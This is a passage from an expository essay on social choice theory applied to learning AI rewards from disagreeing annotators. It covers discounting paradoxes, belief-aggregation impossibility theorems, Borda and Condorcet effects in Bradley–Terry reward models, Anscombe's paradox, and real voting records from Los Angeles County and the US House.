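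The obvious precaution is to include the entire history in the state, as a chatbot that conditions on the whole conversation already does. But two conversations almost never have identical histories, so there would be almost nowhere to join them. Hong and colleagues show that standard methods then become much less efficient, because their error bound grows with the number of possible histories, which is exponential in the length of the interaction. They propose learning a summary that groups histories with similar rewards and futures. This works here only if the rewards include the penalty. Otherwise, the summary may treat a customer who has one remedy the same as a customer who has two.

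The company could instead ask annotators to rate whole chats. Someone who saw a chat with all three remedies would give it a low score. Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that one rating per trajectory is enough to learn a good policy when a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps. The number of trajectories needed then grows with the fourth power of their length. But if a trajectory has value only when every step succeeds, any offline method may need on the order of 2 to the power H trajectories, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is about a million. Whole-chat ratings capture interactions between steps, but in the worst case a company could not collect enough of them.

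### Contributors who differ in patience

Even when the state is complete and the rewards add up, the guarantee can fail because contributors discount the future differently. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that must choose between work and play every day. The two objectives could belong to one person or to two contributors. A day of play is worth 0.5 to the play objective, whose discount factor is 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3 to the work objective, whose discount factor is 0.9. Adding the two totals gives these values:

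| Plan | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Play forever | 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent is in the same state with the same rewards, so it makes the same calculation and plays again. It goes on playing forever, which has the lowest value in the table. To carry out the best plan, the agent would have to remember that it had already played.

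An annotator who held only the play objective would still endorse playing forever. It is the best possible outcome for that objective, so no alternative dominates it. If the two objectives belonged to different annotators, the impatient one would get everything and the patient one nothing, even though the company weighted them equally.

Pitis proves that no choice of weights removes the difficulty. The theorem assumes that each contributor's preferences satisfy the first two axioms below and requires the group preference to satisfy all four.

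1. *Expected utility.* Preferences over uncertain prospects obey the standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, so a utility function whose average determines every choice can represent them.
2. *Dynamic consistency.* Someone who now prefers "action a, then plan X" to "action a, then plan Y" will still prefer X to Y after taking a.
3. *Pareto indifference.* If every contributor is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.
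4. *Technical conditions.* The method works for every set of valid individual preferences, and every contributor can make a difference to the result.

If there are at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two, then no method of aggregation satisfies all four requirements. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's utility is a weighted sum of the contributors' utilities. If everyone but the first contributor is indifferent between two plans, the difference in the plans' value to the group therefore comes only from that contributor's utility. Delaying both plans by one step must shrink this difference by the first contributor's discount factor. By dynamic consistency, the delay must also shrink it by the group's discount factor, so the two factors are equal. The same argument applies to every other contributor, so all the contributors must have the same discount factor, which contradicts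 the requirement that the method work for all preferences.

Pitis avoids the contradiction by letting the reward depend on the past. A developer can also avoid it by applying one discount factor to everybody, but Pitis observes that doing so replaces people's actual preferences with idealised ones. The guarantee therefore applies to what the developer thinks the contributors should want.

A policy without memory can also be one that every contributor would give up for the same alternative. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, describe two owners of a hotel, Alice and Bob, who each earn $3 million a year. If they expand, each pays $1 million once and then earns $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Their totals, in millions of dollars, follow from the formula in the paper:

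| Plan | Alice | Bob | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expand now | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| Wait one year, then expand | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| Wait two years, then expand | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Waiting two years has the highest sum, but it requires an agent that can count. An agent without memory can only expand at once, never expand, or toss the same weighted coin every year. If it expands with probability 1/4 each year, Alice gets 10.00 and Bob 3.67, a sum of 13.67. (The paper gives 1/4 as the probability of not expanding, but its figure of 13.67 requires the reverse.) That sum is higher than either fixed memoryless policy gives, but waiting exactly one year is better for Alice than the yearly coin toss and no worse for Bob. Tossing a coin once at the start, to choose between waiting one year and two, is better for both than tossing one every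 year, giving Alice 10.11 and Bob 3.94.

Alice and Bob receive identical payments, so the problem comes entirely from their different levels of patience. Bahmani and colleagues prove that an agent can achieve the highest sum by tracking the state and the number of steps so far, which takes only a modest amount of memory. A computer can find such a policy efficiently if the discount factors are not too close together. Deciding whether any memoryless policy reaches a given sum is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Requiring a memoryless policy therefore makes the result worse without making the policy easier to find.

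### Contributors who differ in their beliefs

The guarantee also assumes that the annotators agree on the likely results of each action. Suppose the agent can send an expensive gift to an angry customer. Annotator A thinks the gift will almost certainly keep the customer but doesn't care much about keeping them. Annotator B cares a great deal about keeping the customer but expects the gift to fail.

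| | Chance of success | Gain if it works | Loss if it fails | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.01 |
| B | 0.1 | 8 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Averages | 0.5 | 4.05 | 1 | +1.525 |

Both annotators reject the gift. But if the company asks them two separate questions, how likely the gift is to work and how good that would be, and averages the answers to each, the agent sends it. This combines A's optimism with B's enthusiasm. An imaginary annotator with A's probabilities and B's values would rate the gift at +7.1, and that high rating accounts for the result. If the company averaged the two annotators' expected values instead, it would get −0.055 and send nothing.

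The effect doesn't depend on the numbers being this extreme. Whenever two people assign different probabilities to success and neither is certain, some gains and losses would make both reject the act even though their averaged probabilities and utilities favour it. The philosopher Metschl, in *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, traces the pattern to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa in 1968 and gives a version with two risky options. Alice prefers option y to option x by 5.0 to 4.4, and Bob prefers it by 6.9 to 4.1, but their averaged probabilities and utilities favour option x by 6 to 4.45.

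Other ways of combining beliefs and values fail too. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, assume that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values, that the group adopts any belief its members share, and that its choices are always Pareto optimal. They prove that the group must then take its beliefs from a dictator. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the group handles beliefs and values separately. Given some technical restrictions on how the members' beliefs and values are related, only dictatorships satisfy weak versions of the Pareto principle, and no rule satisfies the strong version.

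Allowing people to have less precise beliefs doesn't help much. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets people consider many probability distributions and find some more plausible than others. A group that respects every unanimous preference must still give somebody a weight of zero unless there is a distribution that all its members consider most plausible. Even members with very similar opinions may not have such a distribution in common.

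A policy can respect unanimity if it doesn't need coherent beliefs of its own. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that a Pareto-optimal policy must judge each person's prospects by that person's beliefs. It must also change each person's weight in proportion to how well they predicted what the agent observes. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives a probability of 0.9 that a customer who received a gift will stay, while B gives 0.1. If the customer stays, A's weight becomes nine times B's. If the customer leaves, B's weight becomes nine times A's.

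*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) points out that the policy in effect settles bets between the people it serves. Each of them may endorse it at the start because each expects to win, but the loser may not endorse it afterwards. A claim that someone endorses the policy therefore needs a date. It is also open to dispute whether a policy should respect a unanimous choice that rests on contradictory beliefs, and *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* argues that it need not.

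### What happens when the agent learns something

After deployment, the agent learns facts that the annotators didn't have when they gave their judgments. The company could ask the annotators to revise their judgments and then combine these again, but normally the agent just works from the new facts and the judgments already combined. Dietrich and List (2022), in *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, call a way of combining judgments *dynamically rational* if both procedures always give the same result.

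Majority voting isn't dynamically rational. The example uses three statements: p, "if p then q", and q. In customer-service terms, p could be "the item arrived broken" and q "the customer should get a refund". Each entry below lists the answers to three questions, in order: Did the item arrive broken? Would a broken item call for a refund? Should the customer get one?

| | Before learning that it was broken | After |
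| --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | no, no, yes | yes, no, yes |
| Person 2 | no, yes, no | yes, yes, yes |
| Person 3 | no, no, no | yes, no, no |
| Majority of these answers | no, no, no | yes, no, yes |
| Earlier majority answers, revised | | yes, no, no |

Each person changes as few answers as possible while staying consistent and, if there is a choice, changes the verdict on the refund rather than the rule. Person 2 believed that a broken item would call for a refund, and so now supports one. But the majority had rejected that rule, and the combined record doesn't show that Person 2 accepted it. An agent that revises the combined record refuses the refund, although a new vote would grant it by two to one.

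Dietrich and List prove that this problem affects every agenda with a minimally inconsistent set of more than two members. These are also the agendas on which majority voting can produce inconsistent judgments. On such an agenda, no rule for combining judgments is dynamically rational if it satisfies universal domain and systematicity, doesn't always give the same result, never drops an answer because more people support it, and does more than accept whatever all the members of some fixed group accept. The theorem covers every method of revision that accepts new information, changes nothing when the information is already accepted, and keeps complete and consistent judgments complete and consistent. It doesn't require the group's answers to be consistent, so a company can't avoid the problem by allowing contradictions.

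A group can avoid this problem if it votes only on premises, deduces its conclusions from them, and revises its judgments in the same way. But such a group may be unable to incorporate a new fact that is one of its conclusions.

In the table, each of the two results matches somebody's revised judgments, either Person 1's or Person 3's. A small change to the example produces a result that matches nobody's. Suppose three annotators all believe that an item arrived intact and that the customer should get no refund. All of them would refund a broken item, one because of the warranty, one because of consumer law and one because of a promise in the company's advertising. Each thinks the other two reasons are mistaken. Majority voting rejects each reason by two to one, and it also rejects the refund. If the agent then learns that the item was broken, the combined judgments contain no reason for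 a refund, so it refuses one, even though all three annotators would now give it.

The same difficulty arises with probabilities. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) describes two gentlemen who are considering a duel, each of whom thinks he will probably win. Both prefer to fight, before and after they learn that neither has a superior weapon. If the group averages their original probabilities and then updates the average on this news, fighting has an expected value of about +0.08, so the group chooses to fight. If each man updates first and the group then averages, the value is −0.19, so the group chooses not to fight.

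Dietrich proves that the group can avoid this by averaging values in the ordinary way and combining probabilities geometrically. To do the latter, the group raises each person's probability to a power that serves as its weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products to add up to 1. The order then doesn't matter, but this method doesn't restore the Pareto guarantee. Before the news arrives, it gives fighting a value of −0.74, although both men want to fight.

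## Proofs about rewards learned from people who disagree

A company can average its annotators' values only if it knows those values, and annotators seldom give them as numbers. They say which of two replies they prefer, and the company fits a single reward to everyone's answers. When annotators disagree, this fitting is also a vote, though developers usually think of it as estimation. In the ideal case it follows a well-known voting rule that never overrules a unanimous preference, but the form developers actually use can overrule a preference that every annotator shares.

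### The voting rule inside a reward model

The usual method relies on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. If replies y and z have rewards r(y) and r(z), the model gives the chance that a person prefers y as σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal rewards mean an even chance, and a lead of 1 means a 73% chance. Each recorded comparison adds a penalty, or loss, of

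log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))),

which is large when the losing reply has a much higher reward than the winning one. Training looks for the rewards with the smallest total loss.

When annotators disagree, no set of rewards can satisfy them all. Halpern and colleagues explain which compromise results if the company has compared every pair of replies many times and can give each reply any reward it likes. The rewards then rank the replies by *Borda score*, the chance that a random annotator prefers a reply to a random rival. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the rule in the 18th century. The proof is short:

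1. Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. At the smallest total loss, a tiny change in r(y) makes no difference. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all z equals the average of P(y, z) over all z. (Here z can be y itself, which counts as a tie and adds the same amount to both sides.)
2. The second average is the Borda score of y.
3. The first average is the same increasing function of r(y) for every reply. A reply with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

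Halpern and colleagues show that training the policy multiplies a reply's original probability by a larger factor when the reply has a higher Borda score. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) report the same result for direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

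Suppose the customer-service agent may now grant only one remedy, and a repair is also possible.

| Annotator | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | refund | repair | replacement | store credit |
| B | store credit | repair | refund | replacement |
| C | replacement | repair | store credit | refund |

Each annotator compares the repair with three other remedies and prefers it to two of them, so it wins six of nine comparisons in total. Every other remedy wins four of nine. The best-fitting rewards are 0.69 for the repair and 0 for the rest, so the agent offers a repair. This is every annotator's second choice, and presumably none of them would be outraged by it.

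Borda scores favour broad acceptability over strong support. Suppose three of five annotators rank a refund first, a repair second and a replacement third, while the other two rank the repair first, the replacement second and the refund third. The repair wins seven of its ten comparisons and the refund wins six, although a majority put the refund first. Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of different lengths. One third of users love long summaries (worth 4 to them, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), another third love short ones, with the values for long and short swapped, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones (1 against 0 for the others). Long and short summaries each have a higher average value than medium ones, 1.33 against 1, but medium summaries have the highest Borda score because they win 50.3% of their comparisons.

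The result also depends on which competing replies the company includes. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third reply's share of the sampled replies from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. More data from the same source would not remove this effect.

Borda scores respect unanimity. If every annotator prefers y to z, anyone who prefers z to some third reply also prefers y to it, so y has the higher score. Therefore, if the annotators are consistent and the comparisons are complete, a reward that can take any value for any reply never ranks one reply above another that every annotator prefers.

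### When majorities form a cycle

If the company can no longer offer repairs, three remedies remain. A and B prefer a refund to a replacement, A and C prefer a replacement to store credit, and B and C prefer store credit to a refund. This pattern is a *Condorcet cycle*, which Condorcet noticed in 1785.

No single score can reproduce a cycle, because the refund would need a higher reward than the replacement, the replacement a higher one than the credit, and the credit a higher one than the refund. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) quantify the conflict in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. To match a two-thirds majority, the preferred reply's reward must exceed the other's by log 2, or about 0.69. Three such differences add up to 2.08, but the differences in reward around a closed loop always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three remedies the same reward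 and predicts an even split where the actual split is two to one.

Something other than the annotators' judgments then decides what the agent does. It might be the habits of the original model, or the mix of comparisons. If the company has twice as many comparisons between refunds and replacements as between the other pairs, for example, the refund gets the highest reward. (Maximal lotteries, which choose among the options at random, avoid having to pick one.)

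Whichever remedy the agent grants, two of the three annotators would prefer the same alternative. But the third gets their first choice, so a cycle like this guarantees that a majority is unhappy with the result, not that everyone rejects it. The cycle does no harm if another option beats everything in it, as the repair did.

Replacing individual judgments with majority labels doesn't remove cycles. According to *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), it changes the ranking rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. A reply that wins all its contests then comes first, but the three remedies still tie with one win each. Xiao and colleagues also cite a proof that, even with three annotators, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the replies approaches 1 as the number of replies grows.

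Reward models score a numerical summary of each reply, called an *embedding*, so replies with the same embedding get the same reward. A cycle among such replies may therefore go undetected. Dong and colleagues divide the avoidable loss into a part that comes from treating different replies as the same and a part that comes from preferences no single score fits. A more detailed embedding reduces the first part but can increase the second by exposing more cycles. In their experiments, an intermediate level of detail often gave the lowest total.

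### A reward that contradicts every annotator

A practical reward model must also score replies that nobody has compared, so it cannot give each reply an independent reward. It computes rewards from features of the reply, using weights that all replies share. In the simplest case the reward is *linear*, meaning the model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any of a wide class of other convex losses, can rank two replies in the opposite order from every annotator. This can happen even if the company has every annotator's complete ranking and each annotator's own preferences are linear in the same features. Their counterexample has six replies. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment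 under Loss-Based Rules*, found one that needs only four, and the numbers below follow its pattern.

Suppose each reply has a helpfulness score and a safety score. Two annotators rank replies only by helpfulness, and a third ranks only by safety.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Comparisons won, out of 9 | Fitted linear reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Improved | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5 | −0.004 |
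| Bold | 1 | −2 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Bolder | 3 | −4 | 6 | 0.88 |

All three annotators prefer the improved reply to the plain one because it is slightly better on both features. An unrestricted reward would rank it well ahead, by five wins to two. But the best linear fit, roughly −0.11 × helpfulness − 0.30 × safety, penalises both features the annotators care about and so ranks the plain reply first.

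The disputed comparisons produce these odd weights. Two out of three annotators prefer "bolder" to "bold" and "bold" to "plain", and rewards of about 0.5 for "bold" and 0.9 for "bolder" fit those votes best. The reward therefore nearly doubles from "bold" to "bolder". Helpfulness triples, whereas safety with its sign reversed doubles, so the best fit gives safety a negative weight. A small negative weight on helpfulness corrects most of the remaining error. The unanimous comparison has almost no influence on either weight because its two replies are so similar.

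In this example the mistake disappears once the improved reply is better by more than about 0.06 on each feature. But the reward can also get large differences wrong when the company uses the same weights on new replies. A reply that scored −5 on both features would get a reward of about 2.1, higher than any reply in the table, though every annotator would rank it last. If the annotators had compared it with the plain reply, their unanimous preference for the plain one would have changed the fit. Developers penalise a policy for moving far from the original model, which makes such replies less likely but doesn't correct the reward.

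Disagreement makes the error possible here. If all the annotators ranked replies by the same linear formula, the company could fit their comparisons as closely as it liked by scaling up the weights. When they disagree, a large gap in reward between two disputed replies incurs a heavy loss on the outvoted annotators' comparisons, so the gaps have to stay small. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget, which goes mostly to common comparisons and to those between very different replies. They also show that an explicit limit on the weights can make the reward contradict the annotator even when there is only one.

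Majority labels don't solve this problem either. Ge and colleagues prove that any method that uses only the majority's preference in each pair and must produce a linear ranking will sometimes contradict a unanimous preference. A unanimous preference gets the same majority label as a two-to-one split.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure persists even if the reward is a more flexible function, such as a polynomial of any fixed degree. It also persists for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the parameters have a suitable upper limit. Two features and three annotators are enough in every case, but the number of replies in the counterexample varies. For polynomials of degree d it is d(d + 1) + 2, which gives four replies for a linear reward and 112 for degree ten. For networks, it grows roughly with the cube of the width.

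These theorems are the clearest proof that a standard training method can produce a reward that contradicts a preference all the annotators share. They don't show how often this happens. The counterexamples place replies very precisely, and real reward models are far larger than the networks in the proof, although they must also score replies to a vast number of prompts. Hollender and Kraiczy also find that linear rewards respect unanimity under certain assumptions, including that the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and that the two replies are the same distance apart in every pair. They point out that large groups of annotators are seldom unanimous. The result may matter more when a developer combines a few written principles, each treated as a voter. A reply could then get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

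### Many prompts, one policy

A policy answers many prompts, and an annotator who is outvoted on one may be in the majority on others. Suppose five annotators vote on whether the agent should comply with each of three unrelated requests, and the agent follows the majority each time.

| Annotator | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Agrees with the policy on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | no | no | 1 of 3 |
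| 2 | no | yes | no | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Policy | yes | yes | yes | |

Each yes wins by three votes to two, but three of the five annotators disagree with the policy on most requests. This is *Anscombe's paradox*, which the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe published in 1976. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, note that this policy would lose to its exact opposite if the annotators voted between the two.

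Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, showed that the paradox cannot occur if the majorities average at least three-quarters of the annotators. In the paradox, more than half the annotators each disagree with more than half the answers. More than a quarter of all the annotators' judgments are therefore disagreements, so the majorities average less than three-quarters. In the table they average three-fifths.

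Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, report a proof that the paradox also cannot occur if every pair of voters differs on less than about 41% of the questions. In the table, any two of the first three annotators differ on two requests out of three.

*The Price of Majority Support* (2022) describes a more general form of Wagner's rule. For a share α of the voters to disagree with most of the answers, the average majority must be below 1 − α/2. For everybody to disagree with most of them (α = 1), the average majority would have to be below one half, which is impossible because a majority is by definition more than half.

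The same limit follows from counting. Let n annotators vote on t prompts with two possible answers each. If a majority chose each of the policy's answers, the annotators agree with the policy more than nt/2 times in total, so the average annotator agrees with it on more than t/2 prompts. At least one annotator must therefore agree with the policy on most prompts.

That may not be very reassuring, because "at least one" can mean very few annotators. Suppose 99 annotators vote on 99 prompts. Two of them agree with the whole policy, and the other 97 each agree with 49 of its answers, spread as evenly as possible over the prompts. The total is 2 × 99 + 97 × 49 = 4,951 agreements, and a majority of 50 on every prompt takes only 4,950. So 97 of the 99 annotators can disagree with most of a policy even though every answer in it won a majority vote.

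But if annotators care only about how many answers they agree with, no alternative Pareto-dominates the policy, because following the majority on every prompt maximizes the total number of agreements.

With more than two possible answers, the limit is weaker. An agent that always offers the repair never gives any annotator's first choice. But the Borda scores on each prompt average one half, so the winner scores at least one half. If the policy always picks the Borda winner, at least one annotator must prefer its answers to random rivals at least half the time, averaged over the prompts, which is a low standard if the rivals are poor.

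### What it takes for everyone to object

Annotators with high standards can all reject a policy that stays within the limit. But annotators can all object to most of a policy, or all prefer the same alternative to it, only if at least one assumption in the argument above doesn't hold.

The argument treats every prompt as equally important. Suppose annotators A, B and C vote on three unrelated prompts, and each is outvoted on the prompt they care about most. The numbers in brackets show how much each answer matters to each annotator.

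| Annotator | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes (1) | yes (1) | no (3) |
| B | yes (1) | no (3) | yes (1) |
| C | no (3) | yes (1) | yes (1) |

The majority says yes on every prompt. Each annotator gets the answer they want on two minor prompts but not on a major one, for a total of 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. A policy of answering no every time gives each of them +1, so all three prefer it. The policy that won every vote is therefore Pareto-dominated, even though no annotator's preference on one prompt depends on the answers to the other prompts.

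This requires the annotators to disagree about which prompts matter. If they all gave prompt 3 triple weight, the counting argument would still work, with that prompt counted three times. Baharav and colleagues extend the three-fourths rule to voters with different priorities by weighting each vote by how much the voter cares. In the example, this weighted count gives "no" a three-to-two lead on every prompt. But ordinary comparisons don't record how much an annotator cares, so the company can't use them for this count.

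The argument also depends on judging a policy answer by answer. The original customer-service agent stays within the limit because it agrees with each annotator on two of the three remedies, but all the annotators may still reject the combination.

The guarantee also assumes that everyone votes on every prompt, but Xiao and colleagues note that in practice usually only one person labels each comparison. If 99 annotators each had an eccentric view on a different one of 99 prompts, and each happened to label only that prompt, the policy would consist entirely of eccentric answers, and every annotator would disagree with 98 of them. This is very unlikely under random assignment, where on average only one prompt would go to the annotator with the eccentric view on it. But the example shows that the guarantee comes from majority votes on the prompts, not from the number of annotators.

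Finally, a badly fitted reward may not follow the majority. Suppose the company uses the reward from the helpfulness example on new prompts, where one of the agent's two possible replies is better on both features. Both of the reward's weights are negative, so the agent always chooses the worse reply. All three annotators would then disagree with every answer, even if they cared equally about every prompt and judged each answer on its own.

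## Recorded votes in which the winning combination had little support

The proofs so far use invented ballots. Real elections also decide several questions at once by separate votes, and a few have left records of how each voter answered every question. From these records, we can count how many people voted for the entire winning combination.

Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker collected the best-known examples of their *paradox of multiple elections*, in which the winning combination received the fewest votes.

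### How a combination wins without a vote

Their basic example has 13 voters and three propositions. Below, NYY stands for no on the first proposition and yes on the other two.

| Ballot | Voters | Points each ballot gives NYY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NYY | 0 | +3 |
| YYY | 3 | +1 |
| NNY | 3 | +1 |
| NYN | 3 | +1 |
| NNN | 1 | −1 |
| YYN | 1 | −1 |
| YNY | 1 | −1 |
| YNN | 1 | −3 |

The first proposition fails and the others pass, each by seven votes to six. NYY therefore wins, although it is the only combination with no votes. Thirteen is the smallest number of voters for which this can happen without a tie for last place. With ties, three voters are enough, as the ballots of A, B and C in the customer-service example show.

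The points in the last column explain the result. Each ballot gives a combination one point for every answer they share and subtracts one for every answer that differs. A combination's total is the sum of its margins on the three propositions, so the winner of the separate votes has the highest total because it is the only combination whose margins are all positive. Brams and colleagues split this total into direct and indirect support. *Direct support* is the points gained from ballots for the combination itself minus the points lost from ballots for its exact opposite. *Indirect support* is the points gained from ballots that share two of its answers minus the points lost from ballots that share only one. NYY has −3 points of direct support and +6 of indirect support.

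A combination with no votes can win only if its indirect support is fairly evenly spread. Each ballot that differs from the winner on one answer must be more common than the opposite ballot, as YYY is more common than NNN here.

With two propositions, the winning combination can rank third of the four possible combinations in votes, but not last. With four propositions, it can be the opposite of the most popular ballot. Suppose the company adds a discount to its three remedies. Eight annotators each want three of the four remedies, and each remedy is left out by two of them. Three other annotators want to grant nothing. Every remedy passes by six votes to five, so the agent grants all four. No annotator voted for that package, and granting nothing got the most votes, with three.

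Scarsini (1998) showed in *A strong paradox of multiple elections* that the combinations close to the winner can also receive no votes. For example, suppose seven voters each support four consecutive propositions out of seven, with each voter starting one proposition later than the previous voter and returning to the first proposition after the seventh. Every proposition passes by four votes to three, but every ballot differs from the result on three propositions.

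### Why every Condorcet cycle is an example

The cycle among remedies in the previous section has the same structure. Suppose the company asks each annotator whether a refund is better than a replacement, a replacement better than store credit, and store credit better than a refund. A answers yes, yes, no; B answers yes, no, yes; and C answers no, yes, yes. The customer-service example began with these same three ballots.

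Brams and colleagues prove that if every voter has a consistent ranking and the majorities form a cycle, the winning combination must have no votes. In a cycle, the winning combination is either three yeses or three noes. Answering yes to all three questions would mean preferring each option to the next around a circle, which no consistent ranking allows, and three noes would mean the same circle in reverse.

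With three options, the converse also holds. Suppose the majorities produce a consistent ranking, with x above y and y above z. Each of these two majorities contains more than half the voters, so at least one voter belongs to both, and that voter's ranking matches the majority's.

This guarantee does not hold with four options. If three voters rank the options bacd, cabd and dabc, from best to worst, majority votes between pairs of options produce the consistent ranking abcd, which none of the voters holds. Option a beats every other option, although every voter ranks it second.

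Brams and colleagues take a real example of a cycle from the US House of Representatives in 1846, when members considered whether to attach a ban on slavery in land acquired from Mexico to a $2 million appropriation. They use the political scientist Riker's reconstruction of the preferences of 172 members, and assume that two small groups with uncertain preferences split evenly. The appropriation with the ban then beats the one without it by 93 to 79, the one without it beats doing nothing by 129.5 to 42.5, and doing nothing beats the appropriation with the ban by 107 to 65. But Riker inferred these rankings, and the House never held all three votes.

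### Twenty-eight propositions and three bonds

The California records are better because they contain the actual ballots. In November 1990, about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County had 28 statewide propositions on their ballots. Brams and colleagues found that none of these voters voted for the combination that won in the county.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because 28 yes-or-no answers can be combined in about 268 million ways, so more than 99% of the combinations must have had no votes. Even if every voter had a 60% chance of being on the winning side of each proposition, independently of the others, only about one voter in the county would be expected to match all 28 results. Voters who abstained on any proposition could not match. The most common ballots were those that abstained on everything (1.75% of voters) and those that voted no on everything (1.72%). Only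 0.29% of voters followed every recommendation of the *Los Angeles Times*.

The results for three of the propositions are more informative, because three propositions allow only eight combinations of yes and no votes, few enough for each to attract many voters. One proposition restricted logging and authorized bonds to buy redwood forests, another funded water projects, and the third funded parks and recreation. *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, gives the full count for 1,672,793 ballots.

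| Forests | Water | Parks | Ballots | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | 430,807 | 25.8% |
| no | no | no | 422,916 | 25.3% |
| yes | no | no | 129,729 | 7.8% |
| no | yes | yes | 128,153 | 7.7% |
| yes | no | yes (winner) | 99,176 | 5.9% |
| no | yes | no | 64,102 | 3.8% |
| no | no | yes | 54,629 | 3.3% |
| yes | yes | no | 49,604 | 3.0% |

The remaining 17.6% abstained on at least one of the three. Dividing each of their votes equally among the combinations it was compatible with leaves the winner in fifth place. (The county's winner was not necessarily what California got, since propositions pass or fail statewide and some of the statewide results were different.)

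The two largest groups nearly cancelled each other out, so voters with mixed views decided the result. Brams and colleagues call the winner incoherent by their own measure, but their formula doesn't support this. Among people who voted on all three bonds, the winner has about 120,000 points, of which about 105,000 are direct support, because it was much more popular than its exact opposite. The measure subtracts opposites from each other, so the two largest groups barely affect it.

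They also call the outcome a hodgepodge because it favours the environment on two bonds but not on the third. But a voter could reasonably want forests and parks without paying for flood control, and nearly 100,000 people voted for that combination.

The ballots also don't show whether the other voters disliked the result, because nobody ranked the combinations. Of the people who voted on all three bonds, 52% agreed with the winner on at least two. If voters cared only about the number of matching answers, most of them got a result fairly close to what they wanted. But 62% voted either for everything or for nothing. If all of them disliked compromises, they would have preferred either extreme to the winner. Brams and colleagues think that almost all of these voters would rather have had a compromise than the opposite extreme, which seems likely but can't be confirmed from the ballots.

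### Votes in Congress and federal elections

In 1993 the US House passed President Clinton's budget in August and the NAFTA trade agreement in November. Only 18% of members voted for both, while 36% voted for NAFTA alone, 32% for the budget alone, and 14% against both. The winning combination therefore ranked third of four, the lowest a winning combination can rank when there are two questions.

Party politics mostly explains why few members voted for both the budget and NAFTA. No Republican voted for the budget, while 75% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats voted for NAFTA, so a different coalition passed each bill. Members knew the result of the budget vote when they voted on NAFTA, and the count gives no evidence that supporters of one bill thought it was worse because the other had passed.

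The Revenue Act of 1932 is a closer parallel to a set of linked decisions, because its votes concerned parts of one tax law. The House deleted a sales tax, rejected an income tax provision and added an excise tax. Only 38 members were on the winning side of all three votes, so the winning combination ranked fifth in support among the eight possible combinations.

The evidence from federal elections is weaker. Brams and colleagues had no ballots for these elections, so they counted congressional districts. In 1980 Americans elected a Republican president, a Republican Senate and a Democratic House. Brams and colleagues report that this combination came fourth of eight, with 14.3% of the 315 districts in states with a Senate race. But Democrats won the Senate race in 54% of those districts, so if the districts had been voters, they would have elected a Democratic Senate, and the winning combination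 would have been the one that came third. In 1976 the actual winner, Democrats for all three, was also the most common combination. In ten comparisons of two offices at a time, covering the elections from 1976 to 1992, the winning pair never came lower than second, though Brams and colleagues suspect that counting whole districts and states hides many mixed ballots.

### When the questions are linked

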